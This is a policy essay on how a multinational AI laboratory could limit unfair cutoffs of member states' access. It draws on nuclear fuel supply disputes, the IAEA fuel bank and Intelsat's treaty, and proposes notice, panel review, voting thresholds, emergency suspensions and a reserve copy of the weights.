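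Planning an alternative is easier than building one, and such plans can be abandoned, as Britain's satellite system was. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that after the order, some European experts wanted massive joint investment, while others thought that Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Stanford FSI adds that a coalition of middle powers would have trouble acting together, and that Washington could break it up by offering its members separate deals. An alternative may also keep some of the old dependence, as Turkey's fighter does, because a rival AI laboratory would probably need American chips.

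A member can protect itself more cheaply by using the service less. It could let schools and tax offices use the laboratory's model and keep an open-weight one for hospitals and the army, much as Britain, while still in the EU, decided not to rely on Galileo for defence. The member would get less out of the laboratory every year and have less to lose by leaving, especially in the ministries whose work matters most.

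Some states may look for ways to retaliate instead. A Stanford FSI memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, valuable data and a large market as things a country could withhold from a provider that cut it off. Such a threat could discourage an unfair cutoff, but would also discourage a justified one. The memo also warns that a country may be able to use this leverage only once, because the provider will then find other suppliers.

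A joint laboratory's treaty may ban rival frontier models, as Forethought's draft does. A member that trains a large model of its own because it fears an unfair cutoff would then violate the treaty and give the other members a legitimate reason to cut it off. It could still download an open-weight model as a reserve without breaking any rule.

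## Which rules could limit cutoff to members that leave or break the agreement?

The laboratory has to be able to cut off a state that leaves or breaks the agreement, but unable to cut off one that complies. Technical controls can't enforce this distinction, so the members need rules about when anyone may end a state's access, and the host state needs a reason to follow those rules when it would rather not.

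### Why would the host keep its promise?

Suppose the host could win a trade concession worth $1 billion from State B by making the laboratory cut off B's access. The host deposited $600 million with a neutral bank when it joined, and the bank will pay that money to the victim of any unfair cutoff. The other members would also withhold $900 million in contributions. The host would gain $1 billion from the cutoff but lose $1.5 billion, so it has a reason not to cut B off.

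This stops working if AI gives the host a decisive lead over everyone else. A state that AI had made much richer and safe from any attack could afford to lose the $1.5 billion, and it might gain far more than a trade concession by ignoring the other members. States that expect this may refuse to join, even on terms that would benefit everyone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) leaves to future work the question of whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with such a lead.

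Probably no cutoff rule can solve this problem. Rules protect members only while the host needs something from them, such as chipmaking equipment, researchers or customers. Members can reduce the risk by taking the hardest-to-reverse steps last. For example, a state with its own AI programme could pause it during the first years of membership and keep its chips and staff together, instead of closing it when it joins. A copy of the weights would give only limited protection, because a host with a decisive lead would soon have much better models.

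### What went wrong with promises of nuclear fuel?

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power. A country can buy enriched uranium for its power stations, or it can build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. Suppliers would prefer that it buy the fuel, but the country wants assurance that they won't stop deliveries during an unrelated dispute.

The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), by an expert group that the agency's director general appointed, warns that a state with enrichment plants might cut off its customers to gain leverage, for reasons unrelated to the spread of nuclear weapons. It lists bad experiences with suppliers among the motives for building a national plant.

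In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India with enriched uranium for two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor. In 1978 Congress passed a law that required customers to accept international inspections at all their nuclear sites. India accepted them at Tarapur but not everywhere, and argued that the United States could not add a condition to an existing agreement. The American government replied that it had to follow its own law. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

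The United States had a serious reason for its new condition, but India could fairly complain that the United States added it after they had made their agreement. A joint laboratory could avoid a dispute like this by applying new grounds for cutoff only to members that have accepted them.

Iran's dispute concerned Eurodif, a joint company with an enrichment plant in France. Its partners were France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran, and each was entitled to a share of the uranium in proportion to its investment. Only France had the sensitive technology. Iran also lent $1 billion in the 1970s. After its revolution in 1979, Iran stopped its payments and gave up its nuclear plans. When it later asked for uranium, France refused. The two countries settled the financial side of the dispute in 1991.

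According to the IAEA report, Iran's problem was that, like Italy, it had to pay for uranium it could no longer use, and it got most of its investment back. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that their country can't rely on foreign fuel. The argument suits a government that wants its own enrichment plants, but it persuades people because it is partly true. A refund doesn't replace the fuel a power station needs, and it wouldn't replace access to a model that summarises hospital reports.

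The report also says that Eurodif gave its European partners "irrevocable security of supply". Those partners had no more control over the plant than Iran did, but they had better relations with France.

### How does the fuel bank in Kazakhstan decide whom to help?

The expert group considered fuel reserves that customers could use if they lost a supplier. It noted that if suppliers only promised to set fuel aside, the fuel would be in the countries least trusted by customers who feared a cutoff. It also wanted suppliers to consent in advance to the fuel's release, and it wanted a neutral process for judging whether a customer had kept its own promises.

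The IAEA now owns such a reserve in Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of enriched uranium, typically enough for one full load of a large reactor or three partial reloads, according to the IAEA. A member state can buy from it if it meets five criteria, which the IAEA publishes:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power station.
- The state can't get the fuel from the market, from another state or in any other way.
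- The agency's latest inspection report concludes that the state has not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The agency's board is not considering any problem with inspections in that state.
- The state has a comprehensive inspection agreement that covers the fuel.

The director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. The state pays the full cost of restocking the bank. NTI, the American organisation that pledged the first $50 million for the bank, says that the director general also has the final decision over a second reserve at Angarsk in Russia. Harvey explains in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* that Russia meant this reserve for political disruptions of the market.

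This arrangement helps a customer with enemies, because those enemies can't vote against its request when it needs the fuel. But under the fourth criterion, if they persuade the board to consider a problem with inspections, the state seems to become ineligible before anyone has proved anything. A joint laboratory should end a member's service only after a finding against it, not while an accusation is still open.

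The judge also needs enough information to decide the case. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) doubted that the IAEA's director general could decide, as an earlier proposal required, whether a disruption had technical or commercial causes. The IAEA doesn't know the terms of fuel contracts and has no authority to say which side broke them. The current criteria mostly don't require this decision. In a joint laboratory, whoever judges an accusation of misuse would need access to the logs, which the accused state may have good reasons to keep private.

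Some suppliers wanted a veto over where their uranium went. Rauf (2015) explains that the IAEA's staff objected to these consent rights because a guarantee that depends on the supplier's permission isn't credible. American export rules could create similar rights over a joint laboratory's weights or chips. The laboratory would need a general consent before it opened, since a host that had to approve each member separately could block any of them. It would also need a long-term agreement with its host, because a host can ask for new concessions each time an agreement expires. The fuel bank's host agreement took nearly three and a half years to negotiate and runs for only 10 years.

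### Why did many states still distrust the guarantee?

Early plans for fuel banks would have required customers to give up enrichment, and many developing countries objected. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that they remained suspicious even after the sponsors dropped the demand. The final plan stated that a right to the fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to a national programme.

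In December 2010 the board approved the plan by 28 votes to none. Six countries abstained, including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela, which had all voted against the Russian reserve a year earlier. Argentina and Brazil had their own enrichment plants to protect. Some opponents of the Russian reserve had reportedly complained mainly about the lack of time to consider it, so distrust explains only part of the votes. India voted for the plan as a possible supplier, though it could not have bought from the bank because it still had nuclear sites without inspections.

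The limit on large training runs in Forethought's draft treaty is the type of demand that the bank's sponsors had to drop. A state that accepts this limit would need a stronger guarantee than the IAEA offers, because it would have no programme of its own to fall back on.

Nuclear fuel is also a limited guide for the laboratory, because a fuel cutoff takes longer to have an effect. A reactor with fresh fuel can keep running for a year or more while its owner argues with the supplier. Rauf notes that low-enriched uranium doesn't deteriorate, so a worried country can also store some. The reactor may therefore keep running even if the IAEA takes two months to judge a request. Hosted access can stop within seconds, and a ministry can't store answers to questions it hasn't asked yet. If the laboratory cut off a member and then took two months to judge its case, the member would have gone two months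 without the model even if it won. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to keep serving an accused member until the case was over.

### Could the laboratory copy Intelsat's promise of equal service?

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model, addressed the problem of unfair cutoff by promising service to almost everyone. Its treaty, which the United Nations published as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), sets the main objective of offering international telephone and television links to all areas of the world without discrimination. All customers paid the same rate for the same type of capacity, including telephone companies in non-member countries.

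A member could withdraw from Intelsat with three months' notice. It lost its votes on the day the notice arrived, but after leaving it could still buy capacity at the members' rate. Taiwan's government, which the treaty lists as the Republic of China, gave notice in September 1976 and left that December. The treaty did not require Intelsat to disconnect Taiwan's telephones. According to COMSAT, the American company that managed the satellites in the early years, Intelsat grew to just over 100 member countries, while about 120 countries, territories and possessions used the system full-time.

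This promise has outlasted Intelsat's privatization in 2001 and its purchase by the satellite operator SES in 2025. ITSO (2025), the intergovernmental body that still oversees Intelsat's public duties, lists guaranteed non-discriminatory access among its member states' interests. But satellite operators now have many competitors, so SES probably gives up much less by keeping the promise than the owner of the best AI model would give up by offering equal access.

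If a joint laboratory adopted Intelsat's rule, a member that left would lose its votes and its share of the profits but keep the service. In the exit-loss model, a member whose best alternative trails by 6.5 months loses $3.5 billion over five years when its access ends. It would avoid that loss under Intelsat's rule, so the service would no longer be a reason to stay.

Intelsat didn't need that reason, because leaving a telephone system did not make a country dangerous. The laboratory might not need it for every former member either. It could keep serving a state that leaves peacefully and follows the safety rules for outsiders, and end the service only if the state breaks those rules. Leaving would then cost a state little, and it would lose the full $3.5 billion only if it broke the rules. This arrangement would suit a laboratory concerned mainly with safety, but not one that needs its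 members' money.

The laboratory could also give former members each new model three months late. In the cost model, each month of lag costs a member $100 million a year, so a leaver would lose $1.5 billion over five years, but its services would continue without interruption. The loss would still discourage members from leaving over a small matter. The delay has to be shorter than the lag of the best alternative, or the former member will switch to it.

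### Should a state have to prove that it is harmless before it leaves?

A draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks, has far stricter exit terms. A state may withdraw, with 12 months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, it must help an international agency certify that it cannot train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If there is later credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may still act against it.

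*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer agreement with the same aim, led by the United States and China. It would attract other states with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressure reluctant ones with sanctions. A state outside it would have trouble getting any AI chips.

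Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, has terms between these extremes. According to the IAEA's expert group, any of the three countries could leave with one year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years, and a new national company could take over the plant on its territory. That company would find it hard to expand the plant alone, because the partners had divided research, design and manufacturing among themselves.

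| Agreement | Notice | What a leaver keeps | What a leaver loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 3 months | Service at the same rates | Votes and its share of ownership |
| Urenco | 1 year, after the first ten years | The plant on its territory | Easy access to new centrifuges and research |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 12 months | AI that the agency considers safe | Large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

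Certification would address the danger that a former member, after cutoff, builds its own model with the chips and skills it already has. Certification would also be simpler under hosted access than under a plan that gives members the weights, because inspectors would not have to look for hidden copies. They could count chips, but they could not find every saved answer from the hosted model that might help to train another one.

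But a state that leaves because it feels cheated is unlikely to let inspectors take away its chips. The rule would also make it almost impossible to leave over a legitimate complaint. A joint laboratory could instead let the state keep its chips for other work, but require it during the notice period to let inspectors count them and to agree with the inspectors on a way to detect large training runs. That would be less safe than removing the chips, but more states might accept it.

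A year is also a long time to keep serving a state that intends to leave. If its employees sent 3 million requests a day, the state could save another 1.1 billion answers before the service ended. The laboratory could withhold new models during the notice period, so that these answers all came from an older model.

### How could a cutoff work, step by step?

The following procedure is for a member that the laboratory accuses of breaking the agreement. The time limits are only suggestions.

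1. Notice. The laboratory sends the state a written accusation with its evidence and publishes a summary. The state has 30 days to answer or to fix the problem. This prevents a surprise like the American order of June 2026.

2. Grounds. The treaty lists every permitted reason for a cutoff, such as an attack on another member, a forbidden training run or a year of unpaid contributions. The accusation has to name one, and the laboratory can't replace it later. A trade dispute is not on the list, so the host can't openly use one as a reason. This step adds no time to an ordinary case, but if a state does something harmful that nobody thought to list, the members may need years to amend the treaty.

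3. Decision. A panel of judges and engineers, whom the members chose before any dispute began, examines the logs for 45 days and publishes its findings. If it finds no breach, the case ends. If it does find one, the other members vote within 15 days. The panel prevents a majority from punishing an unpopular state for something it did not do.

4. Interim service. The state keeps its ordinary service until the case is over, although the laboratory may freeze its quota and withhold new models. Otherwise the laboratory could punish a member just by making the case last longer. Interim service adds no days of its own, but it gives a guilty state more time to misuse the model during all the other steps.

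5. Appeal. Arbitrators check within 60 days whether the laboratory followed the rules and whether the evidence supports the finding. This protects the state if the panel was biased or careless. It should also be possible to appeal after leaving. Intelsat's treaty let a former member take a new legal dispute to arbitration, and a case that had begun before its exit continued.

6. Wind-down. Service continues for 90 days after the final decision, so that hospitals and courts can test a replacement. This prevents harm to people who had no part in the breach. In the exit-loss model, it could save the state up to $250 million of its $3.5 billion loss, so the laboratory would give up about 7% of the deterrent.

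7. Return of data and adapters. During the wind-down, the laboratory hands over the state's training examples, test results and adapters, and deletes its own copies. It then can't use them to put pressure on the former member. This takes no extra time if members can download everything during normal membership. The state can't verify the deletion, for the same reason that the laboratory couldn't verify the deletion of a copy of the weights.

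If a case went through every step, a guilty state would keep service for 240 days after the accusation. That is a long delay, but a state with its own copy of the weights could use them indefinitely.

A state that withdraws voluntarily would need no panel, vote or appeal. It could give 90 days' notice and use that time to prepare its replacement. As in Intelsat, it would lose its votes at once, so it could not disrupt decisions about a laboratory it was about to leave.

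### How many members should have to agree?

Votes on a cutoff should not depend on equity, because under Forethought's draft treaty the United States might then be able to cut off a member by itself. Intelsat gave each member state one vote on expulsion. It had to hear the accused state first, and two-thirds of the states present and voting had to agree.

Suppose that one of Forethought's nine founders stands accused and the other eight each have one vote. The evidence is unclear, so each of them has a 20% chance of voting to cut off an innocent state and an 80% chance of voting to cut off a guilty one. If they decide independently, the threshold has these effects:

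| Votes needed out of eight | Chance of cutting off an innocent state | Chance of cutting off a guilty state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 80% |
| 7 | 0.008% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 17% |

Requiring six of eight votes to cut off a member looks like a reasonable compromise, and six is the smallest number that satisfies a two-thirds rule. Under a unanimity rule, a single ally could block the cutoff of a member that broke the agreement.

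Governments don't really decide independently, however. If Germany were the accused state, the Five Eyes members could reach a threshold of five on their own. With a threshold of six, they would have to persuade the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. The host could also pressure several governments at once, which would make an unfair cutoff much more likely than the table suggests. This is another reason to require a finding from the panel before any vote.

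### What if the laboratory can't wait?

A procedure that takes months is too slow if someone in a member's interior ministry is using the model to attack another member's power grid, so the laboratory needs emergency authority to suspend access within minutes. This is also the authority that a hostile host would most like to misuse, so it should be narrow in scope and short in duration.

The laboratory's security team could suspend the accounts that took part in the attack, but not the rest of the state's service. It would have to send its evidence to the state and the panel within 24 hours. The suspension would end after seven days unless the panel confirmed it, and after 30 days unless the members had voted to extend it. The laboratory should need the panel's approval in advance to suspend the same accounts again on the same evidence. Otherwise, it could start a new suspension each time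 one expired.

Compensating a state for a mistaken suspension would then be affordable. A state that gets $2 billion a year from its AI services would lose about $38 million if all of them stopped for a week, but only about $2 million if the suspension covered one ministry with 5% of the use. The host's deposit could pay for this if the host had caused the mistake, and the laboratory could pay in other cases.

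Cutoff was much slower under Intelsat's rules. If a telephone company broke the rules, the board could suspend its rights only after giving it three months to correct the problem. That delay was sensible because Intelsat's users mostly made telephone calls.

Some attackers would spread their work across many accounts, including hospital accounts. The laboratory could then move the whole state to an older, weaker model for the seven days. Most public services would continue, probably with more errors.

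### Would a reserve copy deter the host from blocking service?

These rules bind the laboratory, but the host state could still block the service with soldiers or an export order. The treaty could let the remaining members respond by unlocking a reserve copy of the weights and using it to serve the member that the host had cut off. This copy would be kept in a neutral country, and its key would be split among several holders.

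The waiting period would be difficult to set. The American order of June 2026 lasted 18 days. If the treaty had released a copy after 14 days, the other governments would have received the weights four days before the United States lifted its controls, and nobody could have taken them back. A 30-day wait would have avoided this, but a state that gets $2 billion a year in value from the services would lose $82 million if half of them stopped for those 30 days.

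The reserve would also protect its users from only a small part of the loss. In the exit-loss model, a reserve copy that started immediately would save a state $250 million by avoiding the interruption and another $176 million by initially reducing the lag. Together, these savings are 12% of the state's $3.5 billion loss. The host could still cause the other 88% by withholding its later models.

To protect members against that, the reserve would also have to include the training programs, the data, records of past experiments, and engineers who know how to use them, so that members could continue the work. If the other members could then improve the model as fast as the host does, a cutoff would do them little harm beyond the interruption. The host would also know that a cutoff could create a serious competitor. Half of the computers in Forethought's plan would be outside the United States,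 which would help, although the other members would have to use some of them to serve hospitals rather than to train the model.

The other members also might not act. If the host blocked only State B, then Japan and Germany would still have their own access and might lose it by releasing the reserve, so they might prefer to protest and wait. The treaty could oblige every key holder to release its share once the panel had certified the blockade. Some might still refuse, but the host could not count on enough refusals to prevent the release.

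Giving the weights to several governments would also be a bad remedy for a model with very dangerous abilities. It would be safer to keep the reserve copy on sealed machines outside the host state, with the laboratory's usual filters and permissions. If the panel certified a blockade, these machines would take over the service within days, and no government would receive the weights. The laboratory could switch the service back when the host ended the blockade. A member that wanted its own copy would therefore gain nothing by provoking a blockade.
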